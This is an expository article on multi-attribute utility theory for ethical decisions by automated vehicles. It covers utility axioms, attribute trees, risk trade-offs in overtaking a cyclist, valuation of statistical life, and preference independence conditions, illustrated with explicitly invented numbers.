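# Multi-attribute utility theory for ethical decisions by automated vehicles

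## How an automated vehicle can choose by utility

Multi-attribute utility theory is a branch of decision analysis, which splits a hard choice into parts that people can judge separately and then recombines them by calculation. An analyst scores each possible outcome on several scales and combines the scores into one number, the outcome's utility. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed early uses, from siting airports and power plants to medical treatment. Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2022), in *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems*, proposed the same theory for automated vehicles, whose software makes some or all of the driving decisions. They offer a framework that a government, a manufacturer or a passenger could tailor to their own ethical perspective, and they describe it as "practical, tractable, and transparent". Whether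 the model can represent different ethical views transparently depends on how its parts work, starting with how a vehicle can use a utility.

### The decision loop

An automated vehicle may be following a slow cyclist on a two-lane country road, with an oncoming car a few seconds away. The vehicle can squeeze past within its own lane, cross the centre line to give the cyclist more room, or wait behind.

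Software that chooses by utility repeats the same steps each time new sensor readings arrive. The sensors locate, for example, a cyclist, an oncoming car and the edges of the road. A prediction model then estimates the possible results of each available action and their probabilities, since the cyclist may ride straight on or swerve round a pothole, and the oncoming driver may or may not brake. A utility function scores each possible result. For each action, the software multiplies each result's score by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. The vehicle takes the action with the highest expected utility.

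An *outcome* is one complete way for things to turn out, for example that nobody gets hurt and the trip takes forty seconds longer. Few actions lead to a single outcome for certain, so decision analysts treat each action as a *lottery*, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The *stakeholders* are the people and bodies with an interest in how the vehicle drives, including the cyclist, the passengers, the manufacturer, the insurer and the regulator. An *objective* is something a stakeholder wants more or less of, such as fewer injuries outside the vehicle. Software needs measurements to compute with, so each objective needs an *attribute*, a scale that measures how far the vehicle achieves it, such as the number of people injured or the delay in seconds.

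Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, wrote such a loop out as an algorithm. Their problem was a narrower one than passing a cyclist. They considered vehicles that sometimes have to hand control back to a human, and their software chooses between driving modes (automated, manual, emergency stop) and leaves the steering to a separate path planner. On each pass it reads the sensors, forecasts the surroundings and the driver's attention over a short horizon, typically ten steps of half a second, and rates each mode $d$ by

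$$\psi(d)=\iint u(d,\bar z,\bar Y,\bar\theta,g_t)\;p(\bar Y,\bar\theta\mid D_t)\;d\bar Y\,d\bar\theta .$$

Here $\bar z$ is the planned path, $\bar Y$ the future surroundings, $\bar\theta$ the future state of the driver, $g_t$ the current operating conditions (road, weather, state of the vehicle) and $D_t$ everything the sensors have recorded. The double integral is the equivalent of a probability-weighted sum, but over a continuous range of outcomes instead of a short list.

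To test the loop, Ríos Insua and colleagues simulated a straight single-lane road made of cells, some of which hold a rock or a puddle. Hitting a rock has a utility of −100 and skidding has −10. Each cell crossed adds 0.3 at the top automated speed or 0.2 at the next speed down, plus 0.1 for being in automated mode. A car that takes a puddle at top automated speed skids with probability 0.95, so the expected utility of that cell is 0.95 × (−10) + 0.3 + 0.1 = −9.1. Slowing down by one step gives a utility of 0.3 without that risk, so it is much the better choice. These are toy numbers and shouldn't be read as a moral position, but they still set a rate of trade-off between safety and speed. One collision with a rock cancels the reward from 250 cells at top automated speed. Any utility function that covers both safety and speed contains such a rate, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

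### One attribute, and why it is not enough

Back to the cyclist, with a single attribute: the number of people injured. Suppose the worst case under consideration is three injuries, in a head-on collision. By convention the worst level scores 0 and the best level, no injuries, scores 1. To place one injury between them, an analyst asks a stakeholder to compare one certain injury with a lottery between none and three. Suppose the stakeholder finds the two equally bad when the lottery has a 70% chance of no injuries. One injury then scores 0.7. (The lottery injures 0.9 people on average, slightly fewer than the certain injury does, so this stakeholder is a bit more averse to large accidents than a plain count would be.)

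The table uses invented probabilities, much larger than those of real traffic.

| Action | No injuries (utility 1) | One injury (utility 0.7) | Three injuries (utility 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely, inside the lane | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.99940 |
| Pass widely, over the centre line | 0.9988 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.99894 |
| Wait behind | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.99997 |

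For the close pass, the sum is 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × 0.7 = 0.9994. All three totals are close to 1 because injury is unlikely whatever the vehicle does, but only their order matters for the choice. Waiting has the highest total. The wide pass is the safest option for the cyclist, but it has the lowest total because of the oncoming car.

A vehicle whose only attribute is the number of injuries will stay behind a cyclist for as long as passing carries any more risk than following. At 5 km/h, a kilometre takes twelve minutes, and the attribute doesn't count that time. By the same reasoning, the vehicle would do best not to travel at all. The attribute also treats an injured passenger and an injured cyclist as equivalent. A stakeholder who thinks that a vehicle owes more to people who never chose to ride in it can't express that view unless injuries inside and outside the vehicle are separate attributes.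 The number of injuries also doesn't reflect that crossing the centre line may be illegal.

Adding delay as a second attribute repairs the first fault, but someone then has to weigh delay against injuries. In the table, the close pass has 0.00057 less utility on injuries than waiting. How many minutes saved would make up for that difference is a judgement that can't be calculated. Converting both attributes into money requires the same judgement, because someone has to choose the conversion rate.

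In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a case based on a real incident in which Tesla's driving software stayed behind a cyclist where road markings prohibited overtaking, while a human driver overtook anyway. In the simulation, there is no oncoming car, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, and the vehicle can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. They scored each of these four paths for a policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who cares about time, and a cyclist who cares about safety and comfort. When they combined the scores in a weighted sum with equal coefficients for the three parties, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

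The shape of the scoring curves probably explains part of that result. The cyclist's score for distance is multiplied by $e^{-0.2}$ for each unit of distance inside her safety margin, so if the unit is a metre, the score is still about 0.82 at the moment a car is a full metre too close. Her score also falls when a car follows her for long. Steeper penalties for closeness might well reverse the ranking. Suryana and colleagues scored fixed paths without probabilities, so theirs is not an expected-utility model. The same effect can occur in one, though, so choosing the curves is as much an ethical decision as choosing the coefficients.

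### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem promises

A planner can choose between lotteries by expected utility, multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A very cautious planner might instead take the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. The main argument for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

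Two of the axioms require a person's preferences to be orderly. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or judging them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two axioms contribute more to the theory and are the first to raise ethical problems.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain. If A is arriving early, B is arriving late, and C is killing the cyclist, the axiom implies that some chance of killing the cyclist, perhaps one in many billions, is small enough to accept for the sake of arriving early. Most people who drive behave as if they agreed. Someone who holds that no convenience can justify any added risk of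 death disagrees, and no ordinary utility function represents that view.

*Independence* is the condition that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If a person prefers L to M, then that person also prefers "L with probability $p$, otherwise N" to "M with probability $p$, otherwise N". This condition can conflict with fairness. Suppose that one of two cyclists must suffer an injury and a stakeholder has no preference as to which. Many people would rather toss a coin than settle it in advance, because the coin gives both cyclists a chance of escaping injury. If the description of an outcome records only who gets hurt, this preference violates independence, which implies that any mixture of two equally good certain results is as good as either one.

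The theorem does not specify what to value. A utility function can represent a selfish driver or one who would accept a broken arm to spare a stranger a bruise. Despite the word "utility", the theorem also does not require adding up happiness across society, as utilitarianism does. Nelson (1991), in *A Value-Based Hierarchy of Objectives for Military Decision-Making*, argued that decision analysis in general can serve someone who judges acts by their consequences or someone who judges them by duty, because it needs only a decision-maker who can state a preference. But the preference must also satisfy the axioms, and a sincere moral view may not, as in the case of the driver who rejects every trade between convenience and death.

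The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but it doesn't include a quick way to find it. With six attributes at five levels each, there are 15,625 combinations to score, which is too many to ask a stakeholder about. Multi-attribute utility theory is largely a response to this problem. It identifies conditions under which a person can judge the attributes one at a time, and derives from those conditions a formula for combining the judgements.

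### From hospital blood to automated vehicles

Keeney divided decision analysis into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision-maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. In 1975 he considered the third step the weakest, and his survey describes attempts to strengthen it. Yntema and Klem had asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They built a utility function for each pilot, compared the choices it implied with the pilot's own over forty pairs of situations, and found the match satisfactory. Keeney had worked with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood expire. In 1976, Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the standard treatment, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.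 Their procedure, which Nelson quotes at length, first assumes "a unitary decision maker". That assumption fits a nurse ordering blood much better than a vehicle, because the passenger, the cyclist and the regulator may all want different things.

Keeney (1984) considered the ethics of decision analysis in *Ethics, Decision Analysis, and Public Risk*. He concluded that the method is flexible enough to accommodate utilitarian, deontological (duty-based), libertarian and egalitarian viewpoints, and that ethical scrutiny therefore belongs on each specific application rather than on the method. In 1991 Nelson, a first lieutenant in the US Air Force, applied the approach to military ethics in a master's thesis. He arranged values such as obedience, professional competence and the protection of noncombatants in a hierarchy, and tested the hierarchy on the decision to bomb Schweinfurt in the Second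 World War. To keep the problem manageable, he assumed one decision-maker and two options, to act or not to act.

The vehicle model comes from Keeney's side of this history. Jamson, Risvas and colleagues cite his 1984 argument in *Towards Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper that Naveiro and Ríos Insua co-wrote, when they claim that the model can accommodate several ethical viewpoints. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* cites both that paper and the 1993 edition of the book. It does not cite Nelson, although in 2021 Caballero listed his affiliation as the Air Force Institute of Technology, where Nelson wrote his thesis. The 2021 driving-mode algorithm begins its emergency instructions with "Compute ethical trajectory" but gives no formula for doing so. Caballero and colleagues later supplied a set of objectives, attributes to measure them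 and utility functions to combine them, and tested the framework in simulation. In 2025, Gros, Kester and colleagues set out to represent society's preferences with scoring functions of this general kind in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*.

### Everyday driving as a distribution of risk

Public discussion of vehicle ethics has mostly been about crashes. In the best-known study, the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, visitors to a website chose whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit someone. Diaz-Piedra, Liedo and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal challenges of automated driving*, observe that much of the research also focuses on extreme situations, although daily trade-offs between values are more likely. When a vehicle overtakes a cyclist, for example, each extra centimetre of clearance moves some risk from her to the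 people in the oncoming car and in the vehicle itself. According to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), motion planning distributes risk like this whether or not its designers intend it, and the more vulnerable road users can end up with the larger share.

Designers can change how risk is shared by changing which risks the software counts. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner with a "selfish" setting, which counts only the risk to the vehicle, and an "ethical" setting, which counts the risk to everyone and penalises large differences in risk between individuals.

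Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured how much it matters whose risk an automated vehicle minimises. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and estimated it separately from each road user's perspective, because a cyclist suffers more than a car's passengers in the same collision and may not have seen the car coming. They then simulated 683 scenarios with three versions of a planner. The first minimised the vehicle's own risk, the second everyone else's, and the third the average of the two. All three also weighed risk against progress. At one T-junction, the first version turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the other two stopped and let it pass. Across the scenarios, the third version exposed the vehicle to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the first did, but reduced the risk to each of the other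 road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the vehicle, and the researchers set by hand how unsure those users were about its next move. The direction of the effect is still informative. So is the finding that the version that counted only other people's risk produced the highest total risk of the three, because it put so much risk on the vehicle itself.

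## Turning stakeholders' goals into measurable attributes

The number of people injured was not enough information for even one decision about overtaking a cyclist. Caballero and colleagues use a much longer list of what stakeholders might want from an automated vehicle, arranged as a tree with broad objectives at the top and narrower ones under each. Two companion papers, one by Jamson and colleagues and one by Ríos Insua and Naveiro (2023, in *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos*), present the tree as a table. The table below follows the 2023 version and adds two details from the earlier one: emissions as a measure of environmental harm, and the split of "respect for life" into people inside and outside the vehicle.

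| Group | Objective | Natural attribute | Constructed attribute | Proxy attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Less fuel | Money | – | – |
| Performance | Shorter trip | Time or money | – | – |
| Performance | Less passenger discomfort | – | Yes | Movement of the vehicle |
| Safety | Fewer injuries (inside, outside) | Number of injured | Yes | Number in hospital |
| Safety | Fewer deaths (inside, outside) | Number of deaths, or value of a statistical life | Yes | – |
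| Safety | More respect for life (inside, outside) | Probability of death or injury | Yes | – |
| Safety | Less damage to the vehicle | Money | Yes | – |
| Safety | Less damage to infrastructure | Money | Yes | – |
| Safety | Less environmental harm (global, local) | Money or emissions | Yes | – |
| Reputation | Less harm to the manufacturer's reputation | – | Yes | Media coverage |
| Reputation | Less harm to public perceptions | – | Yes | Media coverage |

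According to Ríos Insua and Naveiro, the group made the tree by reviewing the transport literature for objectives, sorting these into categories with a mind map, and dividing the categories into higher and lower levels. An outside panel of experts then checked the result. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 UK government manual, also recommends settling objectives early, and cites Keeney's view that options matter only for what they achieve. It suggests that when a decision affects several interest groups, the team can involve them directly, study their policy statements, or have team members play their roles. Ríos Insua and Naveiro mention experts but no cyclists or passengers, so the tree may reflect what researchers write about more than what road users care about.

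According to Jamson and colleagues, the ethics of a multi-attribute model depend mainly on its formula, objectives, attributes and weights. Most arguments about vehicle ethics are about weights, but a stakeholder who chooses the objectives and attributes settles much of the model's ethics before anyone discusses the weights.

### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

A *natural attribute* is a commonly used scale that measures the objective itself, such as minutes for trip duration. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) gives the example of measuring harm to fish by the number killed.

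A *constructed attribute* is a scale that analysts create to measure a goal, usually because no common scale exists. Discomfort, for example, has no standard unit, so an analyst might define five levels, from "the passenger reads without looking up" to "the passenger asks to get out", and describe each one closely enough that two observers would choose the same level. Caballero and colleagues cite a published scale for discomfort in automated driving, the "disco-scale" of Siebert, Oehl and colleagues.

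A *proxy attribute* measures something connected with the objective. In the tree, the proxy for discomfort is the movement of the vehicle, which could mean how sharply it brakes and turns. This proxy is practical for software because a vehicle can forecast its own braking over the next five seconds much better than it can forecast a passenger's answers to a questionnaire. But a vehicle that passes smoothly within half a metre of a lorry scores very well on movement even though the passenger may be terrified.

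Ríos Insua and Naveiro themselves used a proxy in a model of lane changing, where they measured the objective of a short trip by the vehicle's speed. This is sensible over a few seconds, since nobody can say how one lane change will affect the arrival time. But it also rewards a vehicle for driving faster towards a red light, which does not shorten the trip.

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational (people can obtain the data and use them) and understandable. The number of deaths does well on all five criteria. The number of people in hospital is easy to understand and record, but it isn't comprehensive, because it leaves out passengers who go home with minor injuries such as a sore neck. Media coverage isn't a direct measure of reputation, and it is hardly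 operational for a vehicle that has half a second to choose. It makes more sense for a manufacturer comparing designs over several months. Jamson and colleagues intend the same set of objectives for both short-term and long-term decisions, so not every attribute has to be usable by a vehicle on the road.

### Whether the tree is complete

Even good attributes are not enough if an important objective is missing. People asked to list their objectives often omit some that they would rank among the most important if they saw them on a fuller list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories or challenged directly with a warning. The headings of a ready-made tree could serve as category prompts, but they would be little help with an objective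 that fits under none of them.

The vehicle tree has at least one such gap, because it has no objective for obeying the law. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also describes driving as a problem with many attributes, and its list includes obeying the law as well as progress, time, collisions, fuel, vehicle wear and passenger experience. Most of the others have a counterpart in the tree. The policymaker in Suryana and colleagues' cyclist simulation, who cared about lane rules, could not express that concern through the tree's objectives.

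The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also cited obeying traffic rules as a reason, and called it a duty to society. Some of their other reasons are hard to place in the tree too. They wanted courteous driving that doesn't threaten other road users, but the tree's discomfort objective covers only people inside the vehicle. They wanted a vehicle to avoid excessive caution that disrupts traffic, but trip duration in the tree appears to refer only to the vehicle's own trip. They also mentioned equal treatment and the protection of animals.

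The tree could leave out lawfulness if traffic law were treated as a hard constraint, a rule that excludes an action whatever its utility. This works for driving on the wrong side of a motorway. It works less well when the vehicle is behind a slow cyclist and the markings prohibit overtaking, because the stakeholders disagree about whether it should ever cross the line. A hard constraint would follow the policymaker's preference and ignore the impatient driver's, while an attribute for lawfulness would at least include their disagreement in the model. The remaining gaps are easier to fix, since an analyst can add the cyclist's fear or the delay to other traffic as new objectives.

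However, each addition makes the model harder to use. *Multi-criteria analysis* puts the typical number of criteria between six and twenty. The tree has eleven lower objectives, or fifteen if the pairs in brackets count separately. Gros and colleagues used six attributes in a Dutch survey. For their own simulation of ethical settings, Ríos Insua and Naveiro kept only trip duration and harm to people inside and outside the vehicle.

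Leaving out an attribute is harmless when every available action scores the same on it. For example, a vehicle passing a cyclist on an empty stretch of road can ignore damage to crash barriers, because all the ways of passing are equal in that respect. The manual advises caution about such deletions if people will use the same model for different problems, and a vehicle meets a different problem every few seconds. On the next bend, it may have to choose between hitting a barrier and hitting a parked car, and barrier damage would then matter.

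### Counting the same harm twice

Overlapping objectives cause the opposite problem, because a harm that appears under two of them has more influence than intended. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives an example from transport, where appraisals sometimes record both the number of accidents avoided and the money value of avoiding them. Both figures can inform a reader, but the final calculation should include only one. The vehicle tree lists the number of deaths and their money value as alternative measures of a single objective, so it avoids double counting if the analyst picks only one.

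Deaths and respect for life are harder to separate. Suppose at most one person can die in a manoeuvre, with probability $p$. The expected utility for deaths already falls as $p$ rises. If $p$ is also the attribute for respect for life, the same increase in risk lowers the total utility a second time.

The manual illustrates a test for such cases with two drug compounds. The analyst takes two options that differ only on the suspect criterion and asks whether the decision-maker prefers either. For the vehicle, suppose one manoeuvre puts a single cyclist at a one-in-a-million risk of death, and another puts each of ten people at a one-in-ten-million risk, with no chance that two of them die together. Both manoeuvres have the same probability of no deaths and the same probability of one death. A decision-maker who is indifferent between them doesn't need a separate attribute for fairness, but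 one who prefers to spread the risk does, because the number of deaths doesn't measure how fairly the risk is shared among individuals.

Keeping that second attribute complicates the theory, because an attribute normally describes how things turned out, whereas a probability of death describes the cyclist's position beforehand. To use it as an attribute, the analyst has to treat exposure to risk as part of the outcome, so that "she survived, having faced a one-in-a-million risk" differs from "she survived, having faced none". This also accommodates the stakeholder who wants to toss a coin between two cyclists, since preferring the coin no longer violates the independence axiom once the outcome includes the chance that each cyclist had. The software must then estimate each person's risk before it can describe an outcome.

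Reputation also overlaps with deaths, because fatal crashes damage a manufacturer's reputation. The test gives different answers for different stakeholders. Between two equally deadly manoeuvres, a manufacturer may well prefer the one that attracts less news coverage, so reputation has separate value to it. A regulator has little reason to share that preference. Using media coverage as the measure could also do serious harm, because a vehicle built to minimise coverage would, other things being equal, put the risk on people whose deaths tend to receive little coverage.

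The two reputation objectives also have the same proxy. Unless the analyst separates coverage of one company from coverage of automated vehicles in general, the calculation will count the same number twice.

Two attributes that rise and fall together can both belong in the model if they measure separate harms. A vehicle that burns more fuel costs its owner more and also emits more, but the owner pays for the fuel while other people suffer most of the pollution. Including both attributes would count part of the pollution damage twice only if the fuel price already included a tax for it.

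### Three ways to measure a risk of death

The *value of a statistical life* is a rate for converting small risks of death into money, based on what people will pay to reduce those risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Nobody knows in advance whose death that would be, and the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because of changes in prices and real incomes.

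Regulators already make the kind of trade-offs that an automated vehicle would have to make. The department sets comparable values for injuries in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). It also sets a monetary value on travel time in its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, which notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel.

Ríos Insua and Naveiro list the value of a statistical life as a natural attribute, alongside the number of deaths. This classification is questionable because someone must choose a conversion rate before deaths can be measured in money. The choice between these measures can also change what the vehicle does.

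The numbers in this version of the cyclist example are invented. The vehicle and the oncoming car each carry two people. If the vehicle passes closely, inside its lane, the cyclist has a 4-in-100-million chance of dying and nobody else is at risk. If it passes widely, over the centre line, her chance falls to 1 in 100 million, but there is also a 1-in-100-million chance of a head-on collision that kills all four people in the cars. The close pass takes 15 seconds longer because the vehicle has to slow down first. At $20 an hour for each of the vehicle's two passengers, the delay costs about $0.167.

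| Measure | Pass closely | Pass widely | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, per 100 million passes | 4 | 5 | Close |
| Deaths at $14.2 million each, plus delay | $0.568 + $0.167 = $0.735 | $0.710 | Wide |
| Highest risk to any one person, per 100 million | 4 | 1 | Wide |

The order reverses because pricing deaths in dollars lets the analyst add the cost of delay. Pricing alone would leave the order unchanged, since it multiplies both death totals by the same number. The wide pass adds $0.142 in expected deaths but saves $0.167 of time. If the value of a statistical life were above about $16.7 million, the close pass would rank first again, so the choice of manoeuvre depends on a figure that economists periodically revise.

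The third measure favours the wide pass for a different reason. It depends only on the risk to the person in the worst position, who in the close pass is the cyclist, and not on how many people share that risk. "Probability of death", the entry in the tree, could also mean the probability that anyone dies. That is 4 in 100 million for the close pass and 2 in 100 million for the wide one, because the head-on collision is a single event however many people it kills. Or it could mean the sum of everyone's probabilities, which is the expected number of deaths and favours the close pass. Until someone specifies whose probability it is, the attribute fails Keeney and Gregory's requirement to be unambiguous, and two engineers could implement it in good faith and build vehicles that behave differently.

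The tree separates people inside the vehicle from people outside it, which also reveals a shift in risk that a combined total would hide. Moving from the close pass to the wide one lowers expected deaths outside the vehicle from 4 to 3 per 100 million and raises expected deaths inside it from 0 to 2.

### What an owner, an insurer and a regulator would keep

Ríos Insua and Naveiro observe that an owner may want to minimise travel time, while an insurer probably cares more about safety. An owner would presumably keep all three performance objectives, along with the safety of people inside and damage to the vehicle. Whether owners would also keep the safety of people outside is a moral question. Ríos Insua and Naveiro aren't optimistic about human drivers. In their lane-changing model, the automated vehicle considers safety inside and outside and trip duration, but the human in the next lane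 considers only their own vehicle's safety and their own trip.

An insurer would keep the attributes tied to claims, which are injuries, deaths, and damage to vehicles and infrastructure. Discomfort and delay would matter little to it. Depending on what the policy covers, it might weigh harm inside the vehicle differently from harm outside it, for commercial rather than ethical reasons.

A regulator has reason to keep the widest set of attributes, including environmental harm and travel time, but to drop the manufacturer's reputation. Public perceptions are a borderline case, since a regulator may want people to trust a technology that saves lives, or may think trust should come from the safety record alone. In Jamson and colleagues' example, the regulator limits injuries and deaths per distance driven and treats people inside and outside the vehicle alike.

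These selections alone can change the decision about the cyclist, even if everyone accepts the same probabilities and prices and nobody sets a weight on ethical grounds. An owner who counts only delay and deaths inside the vehicle prefers the close pass, at $0.167 against $0.284 for the wide one. An insurer that pays $14.2 million for any death and nothing for delay also prefers the close pass, at $0.568 against $0.710. A regulator who counts all deaths and the delay gets the totals in the table and prefers the wide pass.

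Stakeholders can use the same attributes and still value them differently. Keeney (1976) describes a dissertation by another Gros on where to build nuclear power units along the New England coast. Gros used four proxy attributes for every group: cost, population within fifteen miles, temperature of the released cooling water and site capacity. He then assessed separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups, with help from people who knew each group's interests.

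For vehicles, a shared tree of this kind would make omissions easier to find. An owner who didn't care about deaths outside the vehicle would have to give the objective of preventing them a weight of zero, which a regulator inspecting the settings could see. If each stakeholder tailors the tree instead, as Caballero and colleagues' framework allows, the owner's tree may leave that objective out, and the regulator would have to notice that it is missing.

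## When preferences over attributes are independent

An analyst can avoid scoring every possible outcome by asking a stakeholder about one attribute at a time and drawing a separate curve for each, such as one for delay and another for injuries. This works only if the stakeholder's judgement about delay doesn't change with the number of people injured. Decision analysts define this requirement formally in three ways, as preferential, utility and additive independence.

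### Preferential independence

A group of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the others if the ranking of sure outcomes that differ only within the group does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney states the condition for pairs of attributes, where it means that the trade-off between the two does not depend on the levels of the rest.

To test whether preferences over fuel and delay are independent of damage to infrastructure, an analyst can ask people whether they would pay an extra dollar for fuel to arrive two minutes sooner, then ask again supposing that the vehicle dents a crash barrier either way. Most people would probably give the same answer both times, so independence holds for them.

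Preferential independence is less likely to hold for delay and vehicle damage when injuries are the fixed attribute. Suppose something partly blocks the road, and the vehicle can either squeeze through, getting a scrape that costs $800 to repair, or take a ten-minute detour. On an ordinary trip, the owner may well choose the detour. With a passenger bleeding badly in the back seat, the same owner would accept the scrape. The injury is the same in both options, but its presence reverses the owner's preference, so delay and vehicle damage are not preferentially independent of injuries.

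A single attribute meets the condition more easily than a pair does, because people generally prefer less delay to more, whatever else happens.

### Utility independence

Automated vehicles rarely choose between sure outcomes, so the analyst also needs to know whether the stakeholder's willingness to gamble on some attributes changes with the levels of the others. A group of attributes is *utility independent* of the others if the stakeholder's ranking of lotteries over the group does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a lottery with one possible result, but the converse does not hold in general.

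Suppose the main road will make the vehicle ten minutes late for certain. A short cut crosses a railway line. There is a 60% chance that the crossing is open and the vehicle arrives on time, and a 40% chance that it is closed and the vehicle arrives twenty minutes late. The analyst asks which route the stakeholder prefers when there are no injuries, and then when the vehicle is carrying one seriously injured passenger whichever route it takes.

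On an ordinary trip, a stakeholder might score ten minutes late at 0.5, on a scale where arriving on time is 1 and twenty minutes late is 0. The short cut has an expected utility of 0.6, so it is better than the main road. If the car is carrying an injured passenger who can safely wait ten minutes but not twenty, the stakeholder might score ten minutes late at 0.9, which makes the main road better. The stakeholder prefers a shorter delay in both cases, so delay is preferentially independent of injuries. It is not utility independent of them, because no single utility curve for delay gives both choices.

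Preferences about lateness seem to be independent of fuel use. Few people would accept a different risk of being late because a trip used four dollars' worth of fuel instead of three.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a question that an analyst could adapt to test larger groups of attributes. The stakeholder compares staying parked with a drive that ends in either a crash or a successful arrival, and gives the probability of success at which the two options are equally good. The analyst converts this probability into kilometres per collision. To test utility independence, the analyst would repeat the question after changing the level of an attribute that is the same in all three outcomes, such as public trust in automated vehicles. If a regulator demanded more kilometres per collision when trust was low, utility independence would not hold.

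### Additive independence

Attributes are *additively independent* if only the separate probabilities for each attribute matter, and not how outcomes on different attributes occur together. The standard test uses two lotteries, each with two equally likely results:

- an injury together with a long delay, or neither;
- an injury without a delay, or a long delay without an injury.

Suppose one lottery gives a 50% chance of both an injury and a delay and a 50% chance of neither, while a second gives a 50% chance of an injury alone and a 50% chance of a delay alone. The overall chances of an injury and of a delay are the same in both, so additive independence requires the stakeholder to be indifferent between them. A stakeholder who thinks a delay hardly matters once someone is hurt will prefer the first lottery, because in the second the delay happens only on a trip without an injury. Indifference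 is more plausible for fuel and delay, since a commuter may not care whether the trips that use the most fuel are also the late ones.

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gives an example with health and wealth. Being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy has 2, being only wealthy has 1, and being neither has 0. Health is better than illness at either level of wealth, and wealth is better than poverty at either level of health. With only two levels of each attribute, this ordering is enough to make each one utility independent of the other. But the attributes are not additively independent, because a lottery in which all four combinations are equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while an even chance of both or neither has 2.5, even though health and wealth each have a probability of one half in both lotteries. Shoham (1997)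 notes in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* that they would be additively independent if being healthy and wealthy had a utility of 3 instead of 5.

Additive independence implies utility independence. If utilities add up, the fixed attributes contribute the same amount to every lottery being compared, so they can't change how the lotteries rank.

With an additive function, a vehicle's software can forecast injuries and delay separately. Otherwise, it must also forecast how often they occur together, and comparing plans one attribute at a time can rank them incorrectly. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, construct a case in which the total utility is the product of the scores on two attributes. One plan is equally likely to score 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second, or the reverse.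 Its average score on each attribute is 1/2, but its total is always 0. The other plan averages only 5/12 on each attribute, but it scores 1/3 on both half the time, so its expected total is higher, at 1/18.

### What "mutual" adds

Attributes are *mutually* utility independent if every group of them is utility independent of the rest. This is a much stronger condition than each single attribute being utility independent of the others.

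A stakeholder who cares about injuries, delay and discomfort might prefer injury and delay to occur together, because a delay hardly matters to her once someone is hurt. She might also prefer delay and discomfort to occur separately, because she finds a long, rough ride worse than a long ride and a rough ride on separate days. Each attribute can still be utility independent on its own, but the three can't be mutually utility independent. Mutual utility independence leads to a formula in which all attributes interact in the same direction, so she would have to prefer every pair of harms to occur together, prefer every pair to occur separately, or be indifferent for every pair.

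Additive independence implies mutual utility independence, which implies mutual preferential independence (the same requirement applied to outcomes known with certainty). Neither implication holds in reverse.

Checking every group of attributes for independence would be impractical, since eleven attributes form 2,046 groups, not counting the empty group and the full set. Keeney proved that far fewer checks are enough when there are at least three attributes. The analyst picks one attribute, checks that it is utility independent of all the others, and then checks that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The vehicle tree therefore needs eleven checks, and each requires asking the same question with the remaining attributes fixed at several different levels.

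### Whether independence is "natural" for vehicles

Jamson and colleagues write that it is "natural" for most stakeholders' preferences to satisfy mutual preference and utility independence, and they propose multiplicative utility functions for vehicles on that basis. They cite Keeney and Raiffa's textbook but report no test of the assumption. The abstract of Caballero and colleagues' 2022 article mentions validating the tree of objectives and testing the framework in simulation, but not asking stakeholders about independence. Simulation can't show whether a stakeholder's preferences fit the formula, because the simulated vehicle acts on whatever utility function its programmers supply.

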